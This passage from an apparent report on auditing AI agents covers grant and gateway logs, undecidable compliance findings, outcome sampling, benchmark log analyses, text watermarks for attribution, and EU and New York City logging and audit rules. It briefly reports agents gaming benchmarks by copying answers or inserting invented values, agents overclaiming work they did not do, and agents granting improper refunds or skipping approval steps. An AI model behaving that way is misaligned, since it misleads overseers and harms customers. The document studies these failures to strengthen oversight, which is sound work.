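In state D, the server lost an hour of its log in a storage migration. The agent's entry for tx-31 also lacks a correlation identifier, the shared label that lets an auditor match entries in different logs. No surviving record contains a grant for the email, but someone may have issued one, so Zhao argues that reporting a violation would be an error. Zhao would report the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure. This seems important because otherwise a firm could improve its result from "contradicted" to "undecidable" by losing the records that contradict the claim.

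In State E, the agent's log has a valid signature and intact links between entries, but it lists three external emails with attachments while the gateway lists four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypassed the log, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The gateway's log can't be used to tell these apart, because it records the account but not the program that sent the email. Zhao recommends recording both.

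The shared account also makes state C slightly less certain. The gateway proves that someone sent tx-23 from the agent's account, but the evidence that the agent sent it is the agent's own log. Zhao assumes that the agent and its team may leave actions out of their log but never invent them. That is usually reasonable, since few teams would fabricate evidence against their own agent. But an employee who had leaked a document through the shared account might do so to blame the agent.

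Tx-23 contradicts the March claim, while two other emails remain undecidable. Zhao also suggests having the gateway check for a grant before delivering anything, which would have stopped tx-23. All of this relies on the agent's team not controlling the gateway or the authorisation server. An auditor inside the firm may be satisfied that the team doesn't control them, but a client who distrusts the whole firm might not accept any of the three records as independent.

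### A click and an approval

According to the records, the same user acted in both tx-19 and tx-23. The user approved a grant through the authorisation server in tx-19 and clicked to confirm in the agent's chat interface in tx-23. P-7 accepts only the approval in tx-19.

One reason is that the agent's own interface displayed the confirmation and logged the click, so a faulty or manipulated agent could log a click that never happened. The authorisation server keeps its own record and can contact the user without going through the agent. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how existing internet standards could support this. In the July text of this draft (IETF, 2026), the server might send a notification to an authenticator app on the user's phone, where the user approves or denies the request without giving the agent any credentials.

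The other reason is that the grant records what the person agreed to. Grant g-5531 names one recipient and contains the hash of one attachment. If the agent swapped the attachment, the gateway would compute a different hash and the email would no longer match the grant. The log entry for tx-23 lists a recipient and an attachment next to the click, but the auditor has to rely on the agent's claim that the user saw them. For other kinds of request, the same draft describes a short-lived token that links approval even more tightly to a single transaction and stops working if anyone changes the details, such as the amount of a payment.

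The draft allows agents to ask users for confirmation during a task but warns that such exchanges "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The agent must tie them to a grant from the authorisation server. The draft also says that this kind of confirmation may need more design work, because the method it suggests doesn't fit well. An IETF working group has adopted the draft, and a successor replaced it in September 2026, so the details may still change.

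The draft's minimum list for audit logs includes the agent, the tool, the requested action, the decision and a correlation identifier, which would have helped with tx-31. It doesn't include the recipient or the attachment, so a firm could log everything on the list and still be unable to decide P-7 for any email it had sent.

Brömme (2026) proposes in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* that every piece of evidence about an agent should come with the assumptions behind it and a statement of what it doesn't establish. For a recorded approval, the auditor must separately verify who the approver was, their role, what they had authority to approve, whether the approval was still valid, and which policy version applied. Even if all of that is in order, the record doesn't show that the decision was wise or legally sufficient, or that the approver understood its consequences.

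Someone might object that batch approval makes this worse, and that a person should approve each email separately. Zhao replies that constant requests may encourage automation bias, the habit of accepting whatever a machine proposes, and that a grant for a defined batch can still be checked. Zhao is right that the grant can be checked, but a person might pay just as little attention to a list of forty documents as to forty separate requests, and the grant log would look the same whether or not they had read the list carefully.

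### Same records, different worlds

The undecidable findings in the March case all have the same logical basis, which Zhao states as a lemma. Suppose an auditor has only the agent's log, which lists emails a and b, both of which had valid grants. The agent may have sent only those two emails, or it may also have sent email c without a grant and left it out of the log. The log is the same in both scenarios, but the claim that every email had a grant is true only in the first.

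A decision rule that uses only the log must give the same answer in both worlds. "Supported" would be wrong in the second world, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first. A rule that never gives a wrong answer must therefore return "undecidable".

A gateway log can distinguish the two worlds, because it contains c only if the agent sent it. An entry for c doesn't show whether c had a grant. But if the grant log is complete and has no grant for c, the claim is false in every world that fits the records.

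Refuting a universal claim therefore takes less evidence than supporting one. If the agent sent 200 emails with attachments in March, one authentic email without a grant is enough to refute the claim, even if the agent's log has lost the entries for the other 199, as long as the grant log is complete. To support the claim, the auditor must match all 200 emails to grants and also have evidence that the agent sent no others. An audited party's own log can't support a universal claim by itself, because it can't establish that no entries are missing.

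An operator can get a supported finding more easily by narrowing the claim to emails that passed through the gateway. The gateway's log then defines the whole set of emails, so nobody has to rule out secret routes. The narrower claim is less reassuring because a client might be worried about such routes.

The lemma also sets a much stricter standard than working auditors use, because it concerns rules that never give a wrong answer in any world, however unlikely. If the harness had not dropped an entry in a year of careful tests, an auditor could reasonably report that a hidden email c was improbable. That would be useful to a client, but it would be an estimate of probability that depended on the tests resembling the month in question.

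### Rules about meaning

P-7 was easy to check because someone had written it for a machine. The client in the office case was instead complaining about a disclosure. A claim that no email the agent sent in March disclosed identifying information can name a policy, a version and a period, and the gateway could keep the full text of every email. The difficulty is the decision rule, because an email that mentions "the only dentist on the island" identifies somebody without containing a name, address or account number.

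The firm could add a field called "contains identifying information" to its log, but a person or a program would have to fill it in, and the auditor would be checking their answer instead of the email. Garg and colleagues faced this problem when they translated US health privacy rules into logic. Their system could read a tag in which the sender stated whose data a message carried, but the tag might not match the text. They classed whether a message really contains a person's data as a subjective question, which in their terms means one that needs human input.

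They estimated that a computer could settle every basic condition in 17 of the law's 84 clauses about transmitting health information, and at least 80% of the basic conditions in another 24. In the other 43, people would have to judge more than 20% of the conditions.

Sometimes even the full text is not enough. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) studies cases in which a correct judgement depends on facts about the world that are missing from the agent's context. It draws on the idea that information may be appropriate in one role or channel but not in another. Whether the dentist's description identifies anyone depends on what the recipient knows about the island. A log of what the agent read and did would not normally include that.

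Reviewers may not answer the question reliably either. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared several ways of judging agents on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. On policy compliance, the evaluators' weighted agreement scores ranged from 0.595 to 0.672, while a baseline that always answered "compliant" scored 0.688. A leading model used as a judge dropped to 0.460 when it also received the policy document. Human annotators agreed with each other only 65% to 74% of the time, and their labels converged only after the question was narrowed to outcomes.

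Those tasks involved company policies in general, so the figures for identifying information could be better or worse. The results still suggest that "a reviewer will decide" is a weak rule unless someone has written down how the reviewer should decide. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* recommends splitting a policy into clauses that a program can check against individual events and parts that need interpretation.

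For the March emails, a program could check that no email contains a name from the client list. The firm could also claim that two reviewers, using version 2 of a written guide, found no identifying information in any email. Both claims are auditable and probably worth making, but neither is the same as the original claim, and both checks could miss the dentist. Zhao leaves rules about meaning outside the method. Nian and colleagues list as an open problem which of these rules a machine could decide and how much more a log would have to record.

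### The trial that Zhao proposes

Zhao has not tested the method even on the structural rules it was built for. The proofs show what follows from the assumptions, and the March case illustrates the reasoning, but neither shows that the method helps auditors reach better findings. The proposal's only experiment, the CatchBench run, scores configurations and does not audit a finished run.

The proposed trial would begin with complete reference records and violations planted among them, so that the correct findings are known in advance. The researchers would then damage the evidence by deleting fields, whole entries or the independent record. They would also trim some logs and sign them again, to recreate the problem in state E. They would count correct findings, correct answers of "undecidable" and false findings of "contradicted", and measure how long each check takes.

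This is a sensible design, and Brandes has already used planted defects on a small scale to test a format check. It would be better to also count false findings of "supported" separately, since those are the errors that would mislead a buyer. Several auditors should also judge each case independently, because a decision rule that seems precise may turn out to be ambiguous. The timing results may matter most to firms, since matching every delivery in a month to a grant could take minutes with good identifiers or weeks without them.

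## From recorded actions to a judgement about outcomes

An auditor who has matched every March email to a grant can report that the agent followed P-7, but the recipients may still have received the wrong documents. An outcome is what changed in the world because of an action, and judging it takes evidence that a policy check doesn't use.

### Three levels of outcome

Suppose a shop's agent refunds a customer $60 for a returned kettle. The immediate effect is that the payment service moves $60 to the customer's card. The effects field of an action record covers immediate effects like this one, or at least the service's reply about them.

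Whether the agent achieved the user's task is a separate question. The shop wanted to refund customers it owed money, so this payment achieves the task only if the shop got the kettle back and $60 was the right amount. A reviewer needs the shop's instructions and the order history to judge that.

An agent's actions can have later consequences for people. A customer whom the agent wrongly refuses may miss a bill payment, and a shop that overpays for long enough may raise its prices. These consequences can take months to appear and usually have other causes as well, and the agent's log rarely records them.

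"The refund succeeded" can therefore be true of the payment but not of the task, so a reviewer should say whether a finding covers the immediate effect or the task. Even the immediate effect needs checking, because the log can be wrong about it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant whose agent was ordering a pizza and side dishes. The log showed three items in the cart and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two.

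### When conduct and outcome disagree

If the shop's policy allows any refund under $100, the agent can follow it and still pay a customer who kept the kettle. Conversely, an agent might pay exactly what the shop owes but use a manager's saved login to skip the approval step. A reviewer who checked only the result would find nothing wrong, because the customer has the right amount and the accounts look correct.

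Real agents have achieved passing results by forbidden methods. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran agents on existing benchmarks (sets of test tasks with known answers) and published the logs. In one benchmark, agents are supposed to reproduce research results by running the original code. Some agents took the answer from the source code without running it, and one edited a script to insert invented values. On a web research benchmark, agents came across the official answer online in eight cases. In at least two of these, the agent carried on without using it, so a log reader has to distinguish finding an answer from relying on it.

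A shortcut matters even when the outcome is good. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that a benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and a success that depends on a shortcut may not survive a small change in the environment. Judging by the outcome alone is easier to defend for a deployed agent, because the customer really does have the money. But the shop requires approval to catch bad refunds, and an agent that skips it on a good refund can skip it on a bad one.

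### A thousand refunds

Suppose a shop's policy lets its agent refund an order if the amount is under $100, the order is less than 30 days old and nobody has already refunded it. In one month, the agent issues 1,000 refunds. Every record shows that the refund passed the policy check, and the payment service accepted every payment.

A reviewer wants to know whether the shop owed each refund. The shop owes a refund only if the goods came back or never arrived, and the policy doesn't mention either condition. The reviewer draws 200 refunds at random, compares each with the warehouse's list of returns and the carrier's delivery records, and finds 14 that the shop did not owe.

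The estimated error rate is 14/200, or 7%, which would be about 70 of the 1,000 refunds. Another sample would probably give a slightly different figure, so the reviewer should also report an interval. Wilson's method, which works reasonably well for small percentages, gives

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is 0.07, n is 200 and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is 4.2% to 11.4%, or between 42 and 114 refunds. This is a little cautious, because the reviewer has already checked a fifth of the batch. Allowing for that narrows the interval to about 4.4% to 10.9%.

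If the reviewer had found no errors, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.5%, or 15 refunds. Random sampling also matters because few customers complain about money they shouldn't have received, so a review that began from complaints would have missed most of these errors.

The interval accounts only for sampling error. If the warehouse forgot to scan some parcels, a few of the 14 refunds judged wrong may have been correct. The 7% is also a share of refunds, not dollars, so the share of money lost could be higher or lower. And the sample includes only refunds, so it misses customers whom the agent wrongly refused. To find those cases, the reviewer would have to sample from the requests.

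The records lack a field for evidence that the refund was owed, such as the warehouse's receipt number for the return or the carrier's report of a lost parcel. With that field, a daily search of all records for blanks would have listed the suspect refunds within a day. The harness should copy the receipt number from the warehouse's system, because a number typed by the agent would be unverified. Matching the refunds to a bank ledger would not have helped, since the ledger shows only that money left the account, not whether the shop owed it.

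The agent complied with its policy in all 14 cases, so the fault may lie mostly with whoever wrote the policy. The context provenance field could change that view if it shows that the agent read "not returned" in the warehouse record and paid anyway, which is worse than failing to check a record it was never told to check.

### What final scores hid

Benchmarks offer the best evidence so far that reading logs can change a judgement about outcomes, because many runs have both a score and a public log.

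Kapoor and colleagues tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. The team then analysed 2,184 transcripts from four of the benchmarks with Docent, a tool in which a language model searches transcripts for behaviour that a person has described.

A web agent that gives no answer scores zero, and so does one that leaks the user's credit card details while failing the task. In TAU-bench Airline, where agents serve simulated airline customers, one agent refunded $200 for a delay when its instructions allowed $100. Another charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer whose budget was $1,000.

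Those two cases come from a version of the airline agent whose results the team later threw out. After spending about $1,000 on the runs, the team found through Docent that the worked examples given to that agent included questions from the test itself. The two cases illustrate what a score can miss, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often agents overcharge people.

Some of the findings also need a comparison with successful runs. In two benchmarks, the agent's final answer broke an explicit instruction in more than 60% of failed tasks, but it also did so in 45% of successful tasks in one benchmark and 28% in the other. Breaking an instruction is therefore not enough to explain the failures.

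Kirgis and colleagues read the logs of 13 models on the 50 airline tasks to check whether the agent caused each failure. They found that half the tasks were faulty. Nine had answer keys that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Removing the faulty tasks raised the models' average pass^5, the chance that an agent succeeds on all five attempts at a task, from 20.8% to 40.0%.

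Those two averages imply that agents scored about 1.6% on the faulty half. The researchers had used very low success to help find possible faults, so some of the increase comes from how they selected the tasks. But they checked every task by hand, and a separate review by an Amazon team reached the same verdict on 41 of the 50.

The logs also showed differences between agents with similar scores. On 13 sound tasks in which the simulated customer pressed for an exception, GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade, though their pass^5 scores were roughly equal. A shop that wanted an agent to handle refunds would probably care more about this difference than about the score.

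### When the record credits the wrong party

In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) recomputed the leaderboard's results from public files and found errors in its records. On airline tasks that involve the database, the leaderboard's general-purpose agent trailed a purpose-built one by 13 percentage points. The grader ran only when a conversation formally ended, and the general-purpose agent often finished in a way that didn't count as an ending. As a result, the grader scored only 51% of that agent's conversations, and the software stored the rest as failures.

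When Liu graded the rest under the same rule, the agent's accuracy rose from 30% to 43% and the overall gap closed. Most of the gain came from tasks that require no change to the database. The rule passes those whenever the database ends up unchanged, so an agent can pass them by doing nothing. But 23 of the newly passed conversations did require a change, so the leaderboard had listed solved tasks as failures.

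Liu also found the grader's actions listed as the agent's in 68% of 2,334 airline records. The grader works out what the database should look like by replaying the correct actions through the same software the agent used, which adds them to the same list. Fifty-eight records showed the complete correct sequence even though the agent had made no tool calls. An auditor who trusted such a record would credit the agent with work it never did. A field that identifies who performed each action would prevent this.

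The leaderboard's maintainers confirmed the errors and posted warnings within five weeks, but they left the archived numbers as they were.

Regrading old runs can introduce new errors. Liu regraded saved logs with tau2-bench's own command, which rebuilt the test environment for four files without the simulated customer's tools. The scores for those files fell by 59 to 82 points, but the program still printed a plausible-looking result.

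### How reliable the readers are

People read logs slowly. In *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026), two researchers labelled each step in 96 logs of web agents according to whether someone would need it to verify the answer. They judged only about a quarter of the 1,177 steps necessary. They agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The work took about 20 hours, or some 12 minutes per log. At that pace, labelling the leaderboard's 21,730 runs would take roughly 4,500 hours.

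An auditor who reads only an agent's closing message can misjudge the outcome. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) found that agents that falsely claimed to have reviewed every file missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file.

Keyword search is fast but crude. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) checked whether models were refusing parts of a cybersecurity test. Searching for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed others, because models phrase refusals in many ways. They switched to a language model running in Inspect Scout, an open-source library for searching logs, and gave it four categories ranging from no refusal to persistent refusal. In early trials, the grading model sometimes continued the test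 instead of grading it.

Dubois and colleagues recommend that people read a sample first, write the definitions, and then check the model's labels against their own. The check should include logs the model did not flag, so that people can find what it missed. They also advise making the model cite the passage behind each finding, because models sometimes report content that isn't in the logs.

The table gives each reader's precision and its recall, the share of real cases that it found.

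| Reader | What it looked for | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, in Kapoor and colleagues | Three kinds of agent behaviour | 87–100% | Not measured |
| GPT-5, in Kirgis and colleagues | Faulty airline tasks | 66% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, in Kirgis and colleagues | Faulty airline tasks | 73% | 96% |
| Amazon's human reviewers, in Kirgis and colleagues | Faulty airline tasks | 83% | 80% |
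| A language model, in Zhang and colleagues | Web pages behind an answer | 80% | 86% |

For the airline tasks, the researchers used their own reading as the standard of correctness, so the Amazon row measures how far two human teams agreed. The models missed less than the Amazon team but raised more false alarms. This suggests using a model to find candidates and a person to confirm them.

False alarms become a bigger problem when faults are rare. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 12 of the 25 sound tasks, and 66% of its flags were correct only because the other half of the tasks were faulty. If one task in ten had been faulty and GPT-5's error rates had stayed the same, only about 18% of its flags would have been correct. Newer models may well do better, but anyone searching for rare misconduct should still expect to discard many flags.

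A model that judges agents' claims can also err in the agents' favour. In the study by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, the model accepted claims far more often than a human reader of the same logs did.

### Better displays and surer reviewers

A clearer display of the log might make human reviewers more reliable. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested this idea in three studies of a web agent, each with twelve participants. The first study used the agent's existing display, a long list of steps with summaries. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of the twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer.

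After trying three alternatives, the researchers built an interface that sets out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They report differences in standard deviations (Hedges' g). Participants found errors faster than before (g = −0.65), but their accuracy hardly changed (g = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (g = 0.85).

Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest gain in accuracy. The rise in misplaced confidence is still a concern for any company that relies on a person to approve an agent's work, because a reviewer who feels sure is unlikely to ask for a second opinion. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often judged it by the agent's process, which they said had seemed "reasonable".

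Zhang and colleagues built HANSEL, a system that picks out the web pages an agent relied on and reopens them for the reviewer with the same search terms and filters. If an agent claims to have found the cheapest flat in Detroit, the reviewer can correct a wrong location on the page and see whether a cheaper flat appears. In a study with 14 participants, people worked faster with HANSEL and reported less effort. The researchers measured both on correctly completed tasks, so the results don't show that people caught more of the agent's errors. Even so, checking the answer on the live page seems a better test of an outcome than reading a tidier account of the steps.

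### Tracing an outcome to its cause

Once a reviewer knows that a refund was wrong, the shop will want to know why. Suppose a manager asks the agent to process refunds, and the agent has a sub-agent check the returns. The sub-agent uses a third-party add-on to query the warehouse's service. It gets back the answer "received", although the parcel belonged to a different order, and the agent pays the refund.

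The chain runs from the manager through the agent, the sub-agent and the add-on to the warehouse service. Nian and colleagues describe how a log can leave gaps in such a chain. It might record the sub-agent's call to the outside service, but not which agent delegated the task or that the sub-agent chose the add-on during the run. A reviewer would then see only the sub-agent and might blame it for somebody else's instruction.

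An unbroken chain shows who asked whom. To find where the mistake entered, the reviewer also has to compare what each party received with what it passed on. If the sub-agent supplied the right order number and the add-on sent a different one to the warehouse, the add-on probably introduced the mistake. If the add-on sent the right number, the warehouse's data may be wrong. The reviewer can make this comparison only if the record includes the arguments and results of every call.

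The order of entries doesn't establish that an earlier step influenced a later one. The log might show the warehouse query at 10:01 and the refund at 10:02, but the agent may have decided to give the refund as soon as it read the customer's angry message at 10:00. Nian and colleagues note that a trace records what each step did but not what it relied on.

A reviewer can test whether the answer to the query led the agent to pay by restoring the run to the moment after the query, changing the answer from "received" to "not received", and letting the agent continue. Language models can respond differently to the same input, so the reviewer needs to run each version several times. If the agent paid in 19 of 20 runs with "received" and in 2 of 20 with "not received", the answer very probably affected its decision. If it paid nearly every time in both versions, the answer had little effect.

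Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis identifies points where agents failed, but can't determine whether fixing a failure would have led to success or just to the next error. On their web research benchmark, agents that recovered from a failed step succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 52% for the others. Recovering may have helped, or easier tasks may have made both recovery and success more likely.

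Some outcomes have several causes. The wrong refund happened because the warehouse gave a false answer and the policy required no independent check. Fixing either would have prevented it. When agents produce a result jointly, Nian and colleagues suggest recovering the network of interactions rather than a single chain. Even a full causal account doesn't determine who should be held responsible for the loss. The person who wrote the policy may bear most of the responsibility without appearing in the log.

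### When only the text survives

Sometimes there is no log to trace, because people paste agents' output into emails and reports and the record of which agent wrote what is left behind or lost. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents a statistical signal designed for these cases, which agents can hide in their text.

Each agent gets a secret key, which slightly shifts the odds of each token (a word or part of a word) that the model might produce next. The shift is too small to notice in a sentence but adds up over a passage. An auditor who holds all the keys then scores the text against each one, averages the scores over a moving window and looks for places where the best match changes. The auditor attributes each stretch between those places to the agent whose key fits best.

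The signal identified the right agent for 82% to 87% of tokens, compared with less than 33% for language models given only the text. Two older ways of hiding a signal in text reached 74% to 84%, so the improvement over them is modest.

The much lower figures of 21.5% to 24.5% come from a harder task on a different dataset, identifying the agent that caused a failure after the researchers had removed the agents' names. Even with complete logs, a model using one of three methods to read the record identified the agent at fault in only 35% to 54% of cases, and the decisive step in 13% to 26%.

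When the names are missing, an accusation based on the signal would be wrong more than three-quarters of the time. The method also assumes that every agent's operator cooperates and that nobody forges another agent's signal. Heavy rewriting gradually erases the signal. The method attributes text rather than tool calls, so if an agent issued a wrong refund and wrote only "Done", the auditor would have very little to score.

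## How AI systems are audited today

Someone trying to work out which agent wrote a leftover passage can examine the agent's own output. Many audits of AI systems have less direct evidence of what an agent did. Depending on what the company provides, an auditor may work from documents about the system, its answers to test queries, statistics about its results, or a log of its actions. These sources would support quite different findings about the office agent.

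| The auditor receives | For the office agent | What the auditor can check | What the auditor can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | The approval policy and a diagram of the harness | Whether the company has a rule and an approval step | Whether anyone used the step in March |
| Query access | An account for giving the agent test tasks | How the agent handles the auditor's test emails | What it did with real ones |
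| Aggregate results | Monthly counts of emails, approvals and complaints | Rates, trends and differences between groups | Any single email, or whether the counts are right |
| Action logs | A record of each tool call | Single actions and the rules that apply to them | Anything the log left out |

An auditor can combine these, and documents sometimes reveal a serious problem quickly. If the office agent has no approval step, a diagram of the harness is enough to show it. But to investigate a complaint about a particular email, the auditor needs the log, and few laws yet require companies to keep one.

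### The EU's duty to keep logs

The EU's AI Act will require logs from high-risk AI systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, grading students and deciding who gets credit. Annex I lists EU laws on products such as medical devices, lifts and toys, and an AI system can be high-risk if it is a safety component of one of these products. The agent that emails account summaries would probably be in neither group, while one that ranked job applicants would usually be in the first.

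According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, a page in its online guide to the EU AI Act, high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and events that help the provider monitor it after sale and the deployer monitor it in use. The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

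Providers and deployers must both keep automatically generated logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. activeMind.legal's *Article 19*, a law firm's copy of the provision, sets out the provider's duty, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires. A deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk must also suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

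Each duty covers only the logs under that party's control. If a hiring agent runs on its provider's servers, the employer may control no logs, and a rejected applicant would depend on the provider's copy. Six months of retention is also short for a dispute. An applicant rejected in March might learn in October that the agent misread her CV. By then both companies could have lawfully deleted the logs, unless someone had decided that hiring calls for a longer period.

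### What Article 12 leaves open

The Act specifies the minimum contents of logs for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which might compare faces in a crowd with a police database. These logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. For every other high-risk system, the provider has to work out what to record. The AAI Institute, in guidance for engineers, also finds that the Act gives no specific instructions on what data to log.

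There is a reasonable argument for this vagueness, since the same article has to cover both a credit-scoring formula and an agent that sends emails, and a list of fields written for the first would have been useless for the second. But the biometric list shows that legislators could be specific. It requires identifying the people who verified a match, which is close to the approval field in an action record. No comparable requirement applies to an agent that rejects job applicants.

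Article 12 also doesn't mention signatures, protection against editing, or comparison with anyone else's records. A hiring agent's provider could log the time and result of each decision but not the documents the agent read, and then argue that this gives "a level of traceability" that suits the purpose. An authority might disagree, but it would have to argue from the three purposes because there is no list of required records to cite. Zhao objects that the Article requires logs without specifying which records would settle a given claim, and found the same gap in the draft standards and guidance available in September 2026.

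Even a clear duty to keep logs can fail in practice. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warned deployers that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often lack proof that the policies cover the AI systems in question, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. An auditor would find these gaps by asking for the logs from a particular month, but not by asking only for the retention policy.

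### Later dates and older systems

None of these logging duties applies yet. The Annex III rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. The rules for Annex I products now start on 2 August 2028. The regulation attributes the delay to late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities, which would have made compliance much more expensive. It does not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26.

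It also exempts many systems. If a provider put a system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply only once its design changes significantly. Selling one unit before that date is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

A company that starts using a hiring agent in November 2027 and never changes its design could therefore avoid these logging duties indefinitely. But most companies soon replace an agent's underlying model, add tools or rewrite its instructions. How many agents ever come under Article 12 may depend on which of these count as significant changes in design. Replacing the model seems the most likely to count, since it can alter everything the agent does.

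For products, the Commission can narrow the duties further where another EU law already gives equal or better protection. It must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. It can narrow Articles 12 and 19 but not Article 26, so a deployer might still have to keep a product's logs even if the provider has a reduced duty to generate them. For machinery, the Commission must instead write matching requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

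The same regulation gives investigators more power. For the systems it supervises directly, the EU's AI Office may order a company to give access to the system, explain it, and retain all data needed to judge compliance. The office may also appoint independent outside auditors. A company can face periodic penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day it resists. However, a retention order only protects data that still exists when the company receives the order.

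AI systems often go on sale without any outside assessment. Among Annex III uses, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessment bodies, so the provider of a hiring agent assesses its own system. The regulation includes a code for bodies that want to assess "Agentic AI", but it groups agents with emerging technologies that no other code covers.

### The unfinished logging standards

Providers expected technical standards to fill in what Article 12 leaves out. If a company follows a European standard that the EU has formally cited under the Act, authorities presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. Two logging standards are in preparation, the international ISO/IEC 24970 and the European prEN 18229-1.

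CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is the May 2026 draft of the European standard, which the two standards bodies sent to their members for comment. It follows Article 12 closely, with separate parts on events that indicate risk, events that indicate a substantial modification, and events for monitoring by providers and deployers. It also covers storage, log protection and regular reassessment of which events to log. According to its cover, the document isn't yet a European Standard and may change without notice.

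iTeh's *prEN 18229-1*, a catalogue entry, gives 30 May 2027 as the expected publication date. That is about six months before the Annex III duties begin, and a company would have to redesign its logs in that time. The date could easily slip, given that late standards were the reason for the postponement.

The European draft relies for some of its requirements on ISO/IEC 24970, which is also not quite finished. In June, Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported that the standard had just reached the final draft stage. In mid-November, the German standards body DIN still listed the European version as a final draft on its project page, *Artificial intelligence*, although the title already included the year 2026.

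Publication of ISO/IEC 24970 may not settle what an agent has to log. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes the standard as designed for use with a risk management system, and the European draft also refers to a standard on risk management. This suggests that each provider's own risk assessment will largely determine which events matter. Two providers of similar hiring agents could then keep rather different logs and both conform. This would be sensible where their risks differ, but it would make the logs harder for an auditor to compare.

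AI providers can already follow a finished standard for documenting and managing their work, but the standard for what their systems record is still a draft. Lagonsin (2026), in *BSI sets AI quality standard for EU high-risk systems*, reported that the British standards body had published EN 18286, on quality management under the AI Act. In the near term, this difference probably favours audits of documents.

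### New York City's audit of results

Since July 2023, New York City has required audits of automated employment decision tools, which score or rank job applicants and candidates for promotion. Under Local Law 144, an employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

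The auditor works mainly from counts of applicants and results. For a tool that selects people, the city's rules define

selection rate = people selected in a category ÷ all applicants in that category

impact ratio = selection rate of a category ÷ selection rate of the most selected category

For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each category that scored above the median of the whole sample. The rules require ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. Suppose a tool screens 900 applicants:

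| Category | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 300 | 114 | 38% | 0.84 |
| White women | 200 | 90 | 45% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 200 | 86 | 43% | 0.96 |
| Black women | 200 | 50 | 25% | 0.56 |

The tool selected 35% of women (140 of 400) and 40% of men, an impact ratio of 0.88. It selected 34% of Black applicants and 40.8% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.83. Both ratios are above 0.80, the level below which US federal guidelines traditionally treat a difference in hiring as evidence of adverse impact. But the tool selected Black women only 56% as often as white women, a gap that appears only when sex and race are combined.

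Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum ratio. An employer could publish the 0.56 ratio and keep using the tool, although it might face claims under ordinary discrimination law. The audit also doesn't measure whether the tool's assessments of applicants were accurate. A tool that picked applicants at random would have ratios near 1 but would be useless for hiring.

The impact ratios depend on who is in the file. Suppose the employer's system had omitted 100 of the 150 Black women whom the tool rejected. The selection rate for Black women would become 50/100, the highest of the four groups, and white men would have the lowest impact ratio, at 0.76. The auditor would reach a badly wrong conclusion from correct arithmetic. As Zhao notes, auditing standards for company accounts distinguish completeness (every event that should be recorded was recorded) from occurrence (the recorded events really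 happened). An impact ratio requires both, and an auditor who receives only a table of totals cannot test for either.

### Who complied

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents required by New York City's Local Law 144, which covers automated hiring tools. They found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. This doesn't show that the other 373 employers broke the law, because an employer needs an audit only if its tool largely replaces human judgement, for instance when the tool's score counts for more than any other factor. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool meets this test and doesn't have to publish the decision.

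A missing report could therefore mean that the employer ignored the law, uses no such tool, or uses one only as a minor input. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance". In the terms used for the March emails, compliance is undecidable from the website, and the missing record is each employer's account of which tools it uses and how.

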